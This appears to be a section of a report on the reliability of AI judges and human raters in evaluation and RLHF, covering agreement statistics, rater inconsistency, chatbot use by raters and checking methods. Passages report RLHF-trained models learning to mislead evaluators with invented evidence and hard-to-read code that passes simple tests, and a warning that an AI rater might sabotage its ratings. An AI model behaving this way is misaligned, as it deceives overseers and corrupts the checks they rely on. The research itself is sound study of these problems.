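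Liu and Böhme (2026), in *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions*, used GPT-5.4 to decide whether a program's reports described known security flaws. Two doctoral students in security independently labelled a random sample of 50 findings from these reports. They agreed with each other on all 50, and the judge's labels matched theirs on 48. In the other two cases, the judge wrongly rejected findings that described the flaw. Its prompt included the official description of each flaw and the code that fixed it, which made the task much easier than assessing findings without a known solution.

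Judges can do well on more subjective tasks too. For *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) wanted thousands of comparisons of AI-generated research ideas and reports, far more than they could get from experts. To test a GPT-5.5 judge, they recruited 50 people with advanced degrees and relevant expertise, and assigned five to compare each of ten pairs of research reports. The judge agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. It also matched the majority of experts on eight of the ten pairs.

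Ten pairs is a very small sample, and the margin of error on the 68% runs from 54% to 80%. A judge can also agree with experts more often than they agree with one another without knowing more than they do. Suppose each expert independently picks the more popular report 70% of the time. Two experts will then agree 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time, but a judge that always picks the more popular report will agree with each expert 70% of the time. Its only advantage over a single expert is consistency, which is still useful to a developer who wants the majority view.

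*EuroExec* (2026), a test of executive decision-making, describes another way an AI judge can look better than it is. The judge's scores correlated more strongly with people's scores than people's scores did with one another. But the judge overrated the best models and underrated the worst, which strengthened the correlation and hid the finer distinctions that people had made.

In medicine, AI judges can agree poorly with human raters. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) had AI judges repeat comparisons that clinical specialists had already made. The judges generally agreed with the specialists about which model was best, but ranked the others differently. The average correlation with the specialists was 0.47 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.27 for Claude Opus 4.8. A panel combining several models had a correlation slightly below zero.

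### Cohen's kappa

Percentage agreement can be misleading when one verdict is much more common than the other. Suppose a person checks 100 replies and finds 10 of them faulty. Judge A passes every reply. Judge B flags 10, five of which the person also flagged. Both judges agree with the person on 90 replies, even though Judge A found none of the faulty replies and Judge B found half of them.

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

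$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each grader passed and flagged items at random but kept their own overall rates. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

| | Observed agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge A** | 90% | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 90% | 0 |
| **Judge B** | 90% | 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% | 0.08 / 0.18 ≈ 0.44 |

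*EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which tests models for undesirable behaviour, compared its AI judge with six human annotators. The judge agreed with the annotators on 86.7% of labels (kappa 0.71), while the annotators agreed with one another on 88.9% (kappa 0.76). By either measure, the judge was nearly as consistent with the annotators as they were with one another.

### When the judge preferred the uncorrected answer

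Don-Yehiya and colleagues obtained much less favourable results in September 2026. They studied the corrections users make during a conversation, such as "No, I said Tuesday, not Thursday". Earlier researchers had concluded that this feedback was too noisy to be of much use, because a reward model gave higher scores to answers that a model had rewritten without the feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues suspected that the grading was at fault.

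The researchers first planted errors in answers so that they would know what was wrong with each one. They used OpenAI's o3 model's answers to 500 difficult questions, mostly about programming, mathematics and logic. Gemini 3 Flash made four damaged versions of each answer. In one it swapped a cause and its effect, in another it removed an essential detail, and in the others it changed a name or number or reversed a piece of logic. For example, removing a condition can turn a database command that deletes inactive users into one that deletes all users. People checked 64 of the damaged answers and confirmed that 92% were now wrong.

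Gemini 3 Flash and a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, then tried to improve each damaged answer, once with a simulated user's correction and once without. The correction raised Gemini's success rate from 86% to 96%, and Qwen's from below 50% to about 80%. Even a comment saying only that the answer was wrong helped a little.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,000 examples of feedback from real conversations. A model first filtered out comments that reflected only one user's wishes, such as a remark that a pasta recipe should be vegan. The user's feedback raised Gemini's success rate from 70% to 89% and Qwen's from 26% to 53%.

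A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then compared the two attempts at each repair without seeing the correction. On the real conversations, it chose the attempt made without feedback more than half the time. Those choices may have been right, because both attempts might have fixed the problem and the one without feedback might have been better in other ways. Don-Yehiya and colleagues therefore looked at the cases in which only the attempt with feedback had fixed the problem.

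| Source of the problem | Model making the repair | Decisive cases | Judge chose the corrected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted error | Gemini 3 Flash | 205 | 55% |
| Planted error | Qwen3-8B | 574 | 81% |
| Real conversation | Gemini 3 Flash | 215 | 34% |
| Real conversation | Qwen3-8B | 274 | 54% |

Few of the misses were ties. For Gemini's repairs of real answers, the judge chose the uncorrected answer 63% of the time.

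The same judge could spot planted errors in an easier comparison. When it was given an original answer and a copy that was identical except for the damage, it chose the original 97% to 99% of the time. An error is harder to notice when comparing two rewritten answers, because they differ in many places.

### Why a model may misjudge what it cannot fix

Don-Yehiya and colleagues propose that a model judges poorly in the cases it cannot correct by itself, because judging and correcting need the same knowledge. In the invented coat example, a model that gets the return date wrong will probably accept the same wrong date when judging another model's answer, but a customer whom the shop has turned away has information that the model lacks.

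In a test of this idea, which again used only the decisive cases, Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen's repairs of planted errors. Gemini chose the corrected answer 88% of the time on problems it had fixed without feedback, and 72% on those it had fixed only with feedback. When Qwen judged its own repairs, it was right 68% of the time, compared with 81% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

These results fit the explanation but don't prove it, because some problems may be hard both to fix and to judge. The judge may also have favoured style. Revisions made with feedback more often changed facts, completeness and logic, while those made without it more often changed tone, conciseness and layout. In a further experiment, Gemini revised its uncorrected answers a second time, so both versions had two rounds of polishing. The judge chose the corrected version in only 34% of the decisive cases.

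The study's main weakness is that a model, again Gemini 3.1 Pro, also decided whether each problem had been fixed, though this time it could see the user's feedback. Its decisions matched those of human annotators well on the planted errors, with a kappa of 0.81, but kappa was only 0.24 on the real conversations. Some of the cases counted as decisive may therefore not have been, and the judge may have been right to prefer the other answer. The figures of 34% and 54% are much less certain than those for the planted errors.

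Don-Yehiya and colleagues had people make the same comparisons only in a small trial. These raters also found the comparisons very difficult, because the answers were long and covered so many subjects. The study therefore does not show that raters would have done better than the judge, but it does suggest that a judge works better when someone tells it where to look.

### Which people does the judge agree with?

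Developers often report a single figure for how well a judge agrees with "humans". Two papers from November 2026 explain why such a figure can be hard to interpret.

Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, tested an AI judge, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, on a public collection of 1,600 news summaries. Three experts and five crowdworkers had rated each summary on four qualities, including coherence and relevance. The judge's scores had correlations of 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' average scores and 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers' average scores.

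Each crowdworker's scores correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the other four, so the crowdworkers were not answering at random. But the experts' scores predicted the crowdworkers' scores no better than the judge's did. Using a larger judge did not improve the prediction either. Between the smallest and largest Qwen models, the average correlation with experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while the correlation with crowdworkers stayed at 0.05 or below.

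The two groups seem to have been rating different things. The experts' scores depended partly on which of 16 summarising systems had written the text, while the crowdworkers' scores depended more on the original news article and hardly at all on the system. The crowdworkers were consistent, but a developer would have learned almost nothing from them about which system was best.

Narayanan does not claim that the experts were right, and the cause of the split is unknown. The experts rated in two rounds and could see each other's first scores before the second, while the crowdworkers rated once, working separately. The study also covers only one dataset and one family of judges. Still, a judge that matches subject experts may not match contract raters or ordinary users, so a developer needs to report whose judgements it used.

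*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) examines how researchers combine human scores. Researchers often compare an AI judge with the median of several people's scores, but compare people with one another individually. This favours the judge, because the median smooths out individual quirks. A fairer method compares each person with the median of the others.

The choice of method can reverse the result. In one dataset, nine students rated how readable pieces of code were. On a scale similar to kappa, the judge's agreement with the median was 0.28 and the students' agreement with one another was 0.23, so the judge appeared to do better. With the fairer method, the students' figure rose to 0.40. (The dataset is small, and the judge's shortfall was within the margin of error.)

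AI judges often look best on items that people disagree about, but this advantage can come from how the items were selected. If researchers select items because three raters disagreed, agreement among those raters will necessarily be low, and a rater who had no part in the selection can appear better. When He and colleagues put a human rater in the judge's place, that person gained a similar apparent advantage.

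Across three datasets on code summaries, descriptions of code changes and readability, people did better overall than the best AI judges from the original studies. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 did not consistently improve the results. Two systems that combine several AI judgements did about as well as people on readability, but not on most of the other tasks.

### CriticGPT: combining raters with an AI critic

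An AI judge can also help a rater instead of replacing one. OpenAI tried this with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to point out mistakes in answers, mainly in code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes how contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code, recorded what they had changed, and then ranked several critiques of the code. OpenAI trained a reward model on these rankings and used it to improve the critic through reinforcement learning.

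CriticGPT caught many more of the planted bugs than contractors did reviewing code without help. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. They wrote fewer comments than CriticGPT and were sometimes unfamiliar with a particular code library.

But CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs and trivial problems. A critic that makes more comments finds more real bugs but also raises more false alarms. When contractors started from CriticGPT's comments and deleted the bad ones, they caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone, with fewer false alarms.

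McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers, mostly unrelated to code, that a contractor had rated flawless. When the critic flagged a problem, other contractors reviewed the answer with its critique, and in 24% of cases they decided that the problem substantially lowered the rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of answers first rated flawless. The comparison favours the critic, because the 24% covers only answers in which it had flagged a problem. Even so, the review shows that some training answers one contractor had rated flawless had real faults.

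McAleese and colleagues did not test whether the extra corrections produced a better chatbot. They warn that critics could remove some human biases but introduce new ones, and that a consistent bias could harm training.

### Giving people the cases that the AI is unsure about

People working with CriticGPT raised fewer false alarms than CriticGPT alone but did not catch more bugs. A later Google DeepMind study, *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), found a way to combine people and AI that was more accurate than either alone. An AI system and paid online participants checked 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers. The system searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times. Its verdict was the most common result, and its confidence was the share of valid attempts that gave that verdict.

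The AI judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly. Individual participants were right 75.1% of the time, and their majority vote was right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, its accuracy was only 60.5%, compared with 71.3% for the participants' majority vote. Using people's verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

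Jain and colleagues then gave participants different kinds of help with the uncertain sentences. Showing them the AI's verdict and reasoning helped when the AI was right, but made them less accurate than unaided participants when it was wrong. The best approach was to show only search results and quotations from web pages. With this help and a majority vote, overall accuracy rose to 91.3%.

As participants gained practice, their unaided accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.7%, and the quotations no longer made a significant difference. Showing participants the AI's full reasoning, verdicts and confidence now made them less accurate. A developer would therefore have to keep testing whether a form of help still worked.

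Jain and colleagues expect people to remain necessary even if AI raters become better at most tasks. People provide the judgements that train and check the AI raters, and they can report changes in what they value. The researchers also warn that a capable AI rater might deliberately sabotage its ratings, so developers need some way to monitor it.

Sending only uncertain cases to people leaves the AI's confident mistakes uncorrected. Based on the reported figures, the AI was wrong about roughly 236 sentences, including about 111 of the 280 uncertain ones. The other 125 or so errors were among the 1,638 sentences it judged confidently. Nobody reviewed those verdicts in the combined method, and these errors were about three-quarters of those that remained at 91.3% accuracy.

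### Errors that the judge does not flag

*Counsel* shows how the same gap can affect an evaluation of the judges themselves. Pisupati and colleagues had AI judges check each step taken by customer service and data analysis agents. Three data scientists, each with more than ten years' experience, then reviewed the steps that a judge had flagged as errors.

| Judge | Correct flag and explanation | Correct flag, poor explanation | Should not have flagged |
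|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, high reasoning effort | 250 | 112 | 68 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low reasoning effort | 157 | 109 | 187 |
| Qwen3-235B | 148 | 68 | 32 |
| **Total** | **555** | **289** | **287** |

About a quarter of the flags were false alarms, and another quarter marked a real error but explained it badly. A wrong explanation can do damage if a developer uses it to repair or train an agent. More reasoning effort cut GPT-OSS-120B's share of false alarms from 41% to 16%.

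The reviewers checked only steps that at least one judge had flagged, because checking the rest would have taken much longer. *Counsel* can therefore show how often a flag was justified, but not how many errors the judges missed. Qwen3 had the lowest share of false alarms, at 13%, but GPT-OSS-120B with high effort found many more real errors in the same set of runs. If Qwen3 had been the only judge, the reviewers would not have seen the errors that only GPT-OSS-120B found.

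A developer can estimate the number of missed errors by having people review a random sample that includes unflagged work. Liu and Böhme drew their 50 findings from everything the programs had reported, including findings that the judge had rejected. Both of the judge's mistakes in that sample were among the rejected findings, so reviewers who checked only the accepted ones would have missed them.

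## How reliable are human ratings?

Two raters may choose differently between the same pair of replies because they want different things from a chatbot. One may have clicked without reading, or missed a mistake that the other noticed, such as the wrong return date in the coat example. Or perhaps neither had a preference, and each picked a reply because the task required a choice.

The developer's records look the same in all these cases. To tell them apart, someone has to ask the same rater again, ask other raters, or check the answer independently.

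| Problem | The same rater, asked again | Other raters | Effect of adding raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest disagreement | Usually repeats the choice | Split in a stable way | Measures the split more precisely |
| Careless or dishonest work | Often changes the choice, unless cheating on purpose | Mostly choose differently | Dilutes the bad ratings if they are few |
| An error that raters cannot see | Repeats the mistake | Make the same mistake | Makes the mistake look certain |
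| No settled view | Often changes the choice | Split unpredictably | Gives a precise average that means little |

### How often raters agree

Developers usually judge the quality of ratings by how often two people make the same choice. With two options, random clicking produces 50% agreement. In 2022, the contractors who produced training data for OpenAI's InstructGPT agreed with one another about 73% of the time. A second group, who had produced none of that data, agreed about 77% of the time. Anthropic did not filter its workers for agreement, and their choices matched those of its researchers only about 63% of the time.

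Later figures seem to depend more on the task than on the raters' qualifications.

| Task | Raters | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Matching findings to known security flaws (Liu and Böhme) | Two doctoral students | 50 out of 50 |
| Labelling undesirable behaviour (*EUDAIMONIA*) | Six annotators | 88.9% |
| Comparing finished professional work (Patwardhan and colleagues) | Experts in the occupation | 71% |
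| Checking medical replies against criteria (Borgohain and Mariathas) | Physicians | 55% to 75% |
| Comparing research reports (Artiles and colleagues) | People with advanced degrees | 58% |

These percentages are not strictly comparable, because Patwardhan and colleagues gave half credit for ties, and people who label behaviour as present or absent can agree often by chance, which Cohen's kappa corrects for. But people agreed most when they could check against a known answer, and least when they had to judge a long report as a whole.

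Moderate agreement can still come from fairly accurate raters. Suppose one of two answers really is better, and each rater independently picks it with probability $p$. Two raters agree if both are right or both are wrong:

$$P(\text{agree}) = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

Agreement of 73% corresponds to a $p$ of about 0.84, so each rater would be right 84% of the time. A majority of three such raters would be right 93% of the time. However, agreement would also be 73% if neither answer were better and 84% of people preferred A, and it would be 100% if every rater made the same mistake.

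Agreement also depends on how the developer chose the raters and the answers. OpenAI's 2022 screening test favoured candidates who ranked answers as the researchers did, so some of the later agreement probably came from hiring like-minded people. Lambert gives an example of two ChatGPT replies so similar in content that any choice between them is bound to be noisy. Some rating scales allow a tie in such cases, but Anthropic's early eight-point scale did not. For training, the company reduced each rating to a winner and a loser, so a slight preference counted as much as a strong one.

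### Ratings with no settled view behind them

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave almost random answers when interviewers repeated a political question months later, because they had no settled view but answered anyway. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many ratings used in RLHF also don't reflect settled views, especially on questions about values. They write that developers should ask whether the ratings express preferences at all before asking how to combine people's preferences.

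Ghafouri and colleagues place ratings on a spectrum from non-attitudes to genuine preferences. A non-attitude is a rating from someone with no real opinion, and it carries no information about values. A constructed preference, in the middle, carries some information, but the rater forms it on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. A genuine preference stays much the same over time and under different wordings. They also describe measurement artefacts, which are ratings that come from confusion about the task.

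A developer can look for unreliable ratings by giving raters equivalent tasks and comparing the results. If people rate an identical item differently on another day, they may have no real opinion about it. If a change of wording changes their rating, they are probably forming a preference on the spot. A rater who favours whichever answer comes first may be saving effort. The developer can also check whether a rater has a coherent position by comparing their scores on different items that involve the same value.

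Most preference datasets do not allow such checks, because raters seldom see the same thing twice. Ghafouri and colleagues found two that do, PRISM and PluriHarms. PRISM contains people's scores for chatbot replies, and in PluriHarms 100 people scored prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. The researchers used software to pick out pairs of similar items that the same person had rated, and counted a gap of at least 15 points between the two scores as an inconsistency.

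By this measure, 20% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 36% of 673 pairs in PluriHarms were inconsistent. The median rater was inconsistent on 56% of their own pairs in PRISM and 37% in PluriHarms, so a few bad raters cannot explain the result. (The overall PRISM rate can be so far below the median only if some raters contributed many consistent pairs, or if the median leaves out raters who had no conflicts.)

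Ghafouri and colleagues then examined 44 PRISM cases in which one person had given different scores to an identical prompt and reply from the same model. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artefacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled view. One rater scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which a reader could see as balanced or evasive. A third gave scores of 1 and 47 to a reply that merely repeated the user's prompt, and the 47 was classified as an artefact.

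The 44 cases are a small and selective sample, because Ghafouri and colleagues included only ratings that had shifted by 15 points or more. They classified the cases partly by judging whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, which helps explain why they counted all the inconsistent ratings of greetings as non-attitudes. PRISM's participants also scored the opening replies of several models side by side, so the same greeting could reasonably get a lower score next to a better one.

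The PluriHarms test of wording avoids some of these problems. It used seven pairs of prompts, three of which Ghafouri and colleagues judged to have the same meaning. On those three, 71% of the pairs of scores were within 15 points, but 17% were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a similar request in different technical language. The rater may not have understood the second wording, which would make this an error the rater could not see rather than a constructed preference.

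### What a filter for consistency might discard

In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13.2 points lower on average than the more consistent half. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts.

The 13-point difference is the gap between the more consistent and less consistent halves of the raters, although the abstract presents it as the effect of filtering. If both halves rated the same number of prompts, removing the less consistent half would raise the average by about 6.6 points.

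The 18.6% figure shows that the choice of raters matters a great deal, but not that the new verdicts were better, because nobody had an independent measure of how harmful each prompt was. When raters are nearly evenly split on a prompt, removing almost any group of them can change the majority. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

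A consistency filter could also favour strict raters even if they think no harder about the prompts. Someone who gives every prompt 100 never contradicts themselves, whereas someone who uses the whole scale has many opportunities to do so. Someone who gives every prompt 0 is just as consistent, but if raters who always give 100 are more common, consistent raters will look stricter on average.

Some apparent inconsistencies are correct judgements. In four of the seven PluriHarms pairs, one prompt was worse than the other. Ghafouri and colleagues used the label "marginally inconsistent" when the two scores differed by 16 to 30 points in the right direction, and 65% of the ratings on these pairs received that label. Filtering by this label would penalise people for noticing a real difference. Raters may also change a score because they have learned something, in which case the later rating is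 the one to keep.

Filtering out inconsistent ratings could also exclude people with mixed feelings. Someone who finds the answer about Kanye West balanced one day and evasive the next has noticed two real features of it. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend giving such ratings less weight or improving the question, instead of discarding them like non-attitudes. They found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little of the inconsistency, so a filter would not obviously exclude one social group more than others, though they could not rule out small effects.

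Consistent ratings do not prove that a rater understood the task. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, and both can apply their own definition consistently. The developer would then see stable disagreement and might build a chatbot that adapts to each person's values, when clearer instructions would have solved the problem.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue against blaming the inconsistency on careless raters, because it also appeared among people who passed attention checks and rated unambiguous items consistently. They also argue that statistical models designed to allow for noisy raters may not correct it, because such models usually assume errors on both sides of a true value, whereas the inconsistent raters in PluriHarms leaned towards leniency.

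### Confident wording and hidden errors

Raters can be attentive, consistent and unanimous but still wrong. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether an answer's tone affected how many errors people found. One group of crowdworkers scored model answers overall, and another marked which of ten kinds of error each answer contained. The overall scores reflected most kinds of error fairly well but underweighted factual mistakes.

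The researchers then instructed models to write more or less assertively, and compared the crowdworkers' labels with labels they made themselves. The crowdworkers were less likely to notice factual errors in assertive answers, even though they were specifically looking for errors. Tone therefore affects more than overall scores, and asking a separate question about accuracy does not fully protect a rating from it.

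Later studies suggest that the problem extends beyond crowdworkers and the models of 2023. Experienced programmers missed many planted bugs in the CriticGPT study, and mistaken AI reasoning misled participants in the Google DeepMind study. Lambert lists other biases, including judging an answer by its opening and preferring long answers.

Training can make human ratings less reliable by selecting for errors that people miss. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) compared small open models before and after reinforcement learning. The models answered questions about long texts from the QuALITY dataset and wrote programs for the APPS benchmark. Evaluators had three to ten minutes to decide whether each answer was correct, and Wen and colleagues compared their decisions with the known answers.

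After training, the models were more convincing but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points on QuALITY and 18.3 on APPS. The trained models supported wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and with consistent but false arguments. Their faulty programs were harder to read and more often passed the simple tests that an evaluator might write.

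Nobody asked the models in this experiment to deceive anyone. If evaluators reject obvious mistakes and accept hidden ones, rewarding models based on those judgements makes hidden mistakes more common. The models had only about 7 billion parameters, so the figures do not describe current systems. The evaluators also had less time than many subject experts get, though some contract raters work under similar limits.

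### When the model knows more than the rater

Preference comparisons rely on the idea that people can recognise a good answer more easily than they can write one, which Lambert calls one of the core intuitions behind the method. For example, someone who cannot do a calculation may still see that the result is far too large. The idea explains how raters can train a model that writes better than they do.

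The advantage disappears when both answers look right. Suppose raters compare a correct answer with a better-written wrong one, spot the error 20% of the time, and otherwise choose by style. The wrong answer then wins 80% of the comparisons, which is odds of 4 to 1. If the model initially gave both answers equally often, reinforcement learning with the earlier penalty coefficient of 0.2 would make it $4^5$, or 1,024, times as likely to give the wrong answer as the correct one. Hiring ten times as many raters with the same skills would only make the estimate of that 80% more precise.

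Using subject experts as raters only delays this problem. OpenAI's panel of physicians rated GPT-5.5 Instant's replies higher than replies written by other physicians. The model's medical advice may have been better, or its replies may have been more complete and easier to read. The ratings alone don't show which explanation is right, so somebody has to check the advice against something independent of the raters, such as clinical guidelines.

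For some tasks, developers can ask raters a smaller question they can answer. A person who could not evaluate a whole legal memo may be able to check whether a quoted sentence appears in the judgment it cites. This is why search results and quotations helped the participants in Google DeepMind's study. This approach is harder to use on a long argument whose individual steps all look plausible.

### Raters who use chatbots

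Raters sometimes hand their work to a chatbot. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox interviewed three contractors on OpenAI projects, two of whom said companies had dismissed people for this. One said "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught". Another admitted using AI and shared what they presented as a termination letter, which mentioned problems with the "authenticity" of their work. This person said they had needed "a little boost" and felt no joy in the job.

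Reviewers look for signs of chatbot use themselves and are not allowed to use AI detectors. Mercor told Cox that it invests heavily in tools and systems to detect misuse. This may be consistent with the ban, because software that records a worker's screen or keystrokes can detect chatbot use without analysing the text. According to Futurism, a Mercor spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that the company had caught some contractors using AI to rate AI outputs.

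This matters even if the chatbot's ratings are good, because developers buy human ratings as a check that is independent of their models, and may use them to test an AI judge. If a rater pastes the coat example into a chatbot that also gives 20 February as the last day, the developer records what looks like human approval of the wrong date. An AI judge that makes the same mistake will then seem to agree with people.

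New Scientist reported in 2026 that many people paid to train AI models use chatbots for the work. *Njerëzit e punësuar për të stërvitur AI pranojnë se po përdorin AI* (Benja, 2026), an Albanian summary of the report, calls it an investigation. The forum user Infrapink posted what appear to be passages from the report, which contain interviews with workers under false names rather than survey results. Alice said she felt no guilt and that only "the sloppiest of users" get caught, because anyone can tell a chatbot to avoid the usual signs. Bob said he had secretly used AI at the training platform Outlier, which then promoted him to a job that involved catching others by looking for chatbots in screenshots that monitoring software took at random moments.

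Interviews like these show that some people do this undetected, but not how common it is. Estimates from online research platforms, where people answer surveys and do small tasks, are better but vary widely. In 2023, researchers estimated that 33% to 46% of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk had used a language model to summarise medical research. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) found that 38.8% of Mechanical Turk participants said they had used AI to complete its survey, compared with none on Prolific, a rival platform. Some of the Mechanical Turk participants may have been clicking at random.

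Asking workers whether they use AI is unreliable, so *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) also examined what they did. Of the Prolific workers surveyed, 11.3% said they had ever used AI on a submission. The study also compared 408 workers' submissions with the timing and content of their ChatGPT conversations, using data the workers had donated. Workers had used AI on about 1% of submissions, and a small group accounted for most of these. Researchers paid for nearly all of the AI-assisted submissions and rejected them no more often than other work.

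Prolific's own study also found little sign of chatbots in surveys. In Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026), the political scientist Sean Westwood points out that the company has a financial interest in that result and objects that outside researchers cannot test its detection tool. The study's participants also all had high approval ratings, so they were probably more reliable than average.

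None of these percentages applies directly to AI training. A Mercor contractor may spend hours writing a rubric under a shrinking time limit, which makes a chatbot's help far more tempting than in a short survey. But Mercor also monitors its contractors' computers and dismisses people it catches using one.

Suspicion of AI use now extends from crowdworkers to researchers. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) surveyed researchers about crowdworkers' use of AI, and ended by asking whether these researchers had used AI to fill in the survey.

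### A rater who chose the worst answers

A fourth contractor told Cox that they sabotaged the training of models for several AI companies. They said they either chose answers at random or purposely picked the worst one. They were unsure how much difference it made, because hundreds of other people were rating prompts too.

The earlier example, in which 100 raters prefer A by 70 to 30, roughly illustrates the effect of bad ratings. If five typical raters switched to choosing the answer they liked less, the expected split would become 68 to 32. Ten raters choosing at random would have the same effect, since each one shifts the expected split half as much. In either case, with a penalty coefficient of 0.2, the trained model would give A 97.7% of the time instead of 98.6%.

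A few raters who deliberately give bad ratings have little effect when many people judge similar answers and most of them agree. They matter more when raters are closely divided or a task has only one rater. A subject expert who writes the only rubric for a question could do lasting harm with one bad criterion. Accidental errors that many raters share can do more damage than sabotage by a few, because there are too few correct ratings to outweigh them.

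### Do time, pay and instructions affect accuracy?

Many raters, including respondents to the Communications Workers of America survey, believe that deadlines lower the quality of their work. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* reproduces an account by a Google rater who had dozens of tasks a day and about ten minutes for each. This testimony describes working conditions but does not measure errors.

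To measure the effect of time limits, a developer would have to give similar raters the same answers under different limits and compare their accuracy. Wen and colleagues compared models before and after training, so their results do not isolate the effect of the time limit. More time would probably help raters most with errors they can find by looking something up or running a program. It would help less with errors they lack the knowledge to recognise.

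There is even less evidence about pay, as none of the sources described in this section compare the accuracy of the same kind of rater at different pay rates. Higher pay may attract better-qualified people and give them more reason to keep the job, but it also makes cheating more profitable. The figures on AI use in surveys suggest that what clients pay for matters as well as how much they pay, because workers lose little by using a chatbot if nearly all AI-assisted submissions earn the full fee.

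The evidence on instructions is stronger. The physicians in Borgohain and Mariathas's study disagreed more often when the wording was ambiguous or context was missing. Ghafouri and colleagues cite survey research in which adding an "I don't know" option changed the answers dramatically. If raters must always choose, some will therefore choose without having a view. Google DeepMind's participants improved with practice, so a rater's first tasks may be less reliable than later ones.

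Ratings can also depend on who gives them. Lambert reports an open question, inspired by the AI researcher John Schulman, about whether the person who writes a prompt should also grade the replies. The writer knows what the prompt meant, but may reward a reply for agreeing with them. Having someone else grade the replies would reduce that risk but make long conversations impractical, because someone has to choose a reply before the conversation can continue.

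### How developers check ratings

The simplest check is overlap, or giving the same item to several raters. If two raters are each right 84% of the time and make independent mistakes, they will both choose the worse answer on only 2.6% of items. A developer can save money by adding a third rater only when the first two disagree, but then nobody rechecks the items on which both missed the same error. Overlap also multiplies the cost of every item, which is why OpenAI used one contractor for most InstructGPT comparisons.

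Majority voting removes random mistakes well but handles honest disagreement poorly. If 40% of users want brief replies and 60% want long ones, a majority vote on every item can remove the minority's preference from the data. Keeping the individual votes at least lets the developer see the split.

Developers also use seeded questions, items with known answers that they hide among ordinary tasks. Suppose each rater gets ten and must answer eight correctly. Someone guessing between two options has a 5.5% chance of passing. But if the seeded questions are as hard as ordinary tasks, about 21% of raters who are right 84% of the time would fail. Developers can avoid this by making the questions easier, but easy questions mostly detect raters who are not reading the tasks. A rater who secretly uses a chatbot will probably pass them. The known answers can also be wrong if they come from people with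 the same blind spots as the raters.

Repeating an item tests whether a rater is consistent. Someone who clicks at random will often fail, but a saboteur who always picks the worst answer will pass. Seeded questions, whose correct answers are already known, would expose the saboteur unless they are easy enough to recognise as tests. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that repeating every item would cost too much, and suggest repeating a small subset.

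An expert reviewer may know more than the rater. *TRACER* (2026), a project that trained models to imitate users, had ten annotators and a reviewer who checked random samples of their work. Random samples can miss rare problems. If 1% of submissions involve a chatbot, a reviewer who reads 20 at random has an 82% chance of seeing none of them. Since a few people seem to do most of the AI-assisted work, it makes sense to sample some work from every rater and then check more from those whose work looks suspicious.

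Buyers can also review the data between deliveries. Lambert describes a typical contract in which a supplier delivers preference data in weekly batches over six weeks. The first weeks are partly for refining the instructions, and the buyer expects to discard more of the early batches. By the fourth or fifth week, the data should visibly improve the model. A team whose tests cannot detect this improvement has little basis for correcting the supplier, and Lambert thinks developers probably spend millions of dollars on such data without using it in their final models.

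Reviewers may share the rater's misunderstandings or be too rushed to check the facts. The CriticGPT study suggests that they may also miss many errors if they are not shown where to look.

Instead of removing a doubtful rater, a developer can give that person's choices less weight. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest multiplying each rater's contribution to the reward model's loss by a reliability score:

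$$L = \sum_a \text{Reliability}_a \cdot L_a$$

$L_a$ is the loss from rater $a$'s comparisons. The reliability score could be the average result of several consistency checks, or the worst result.

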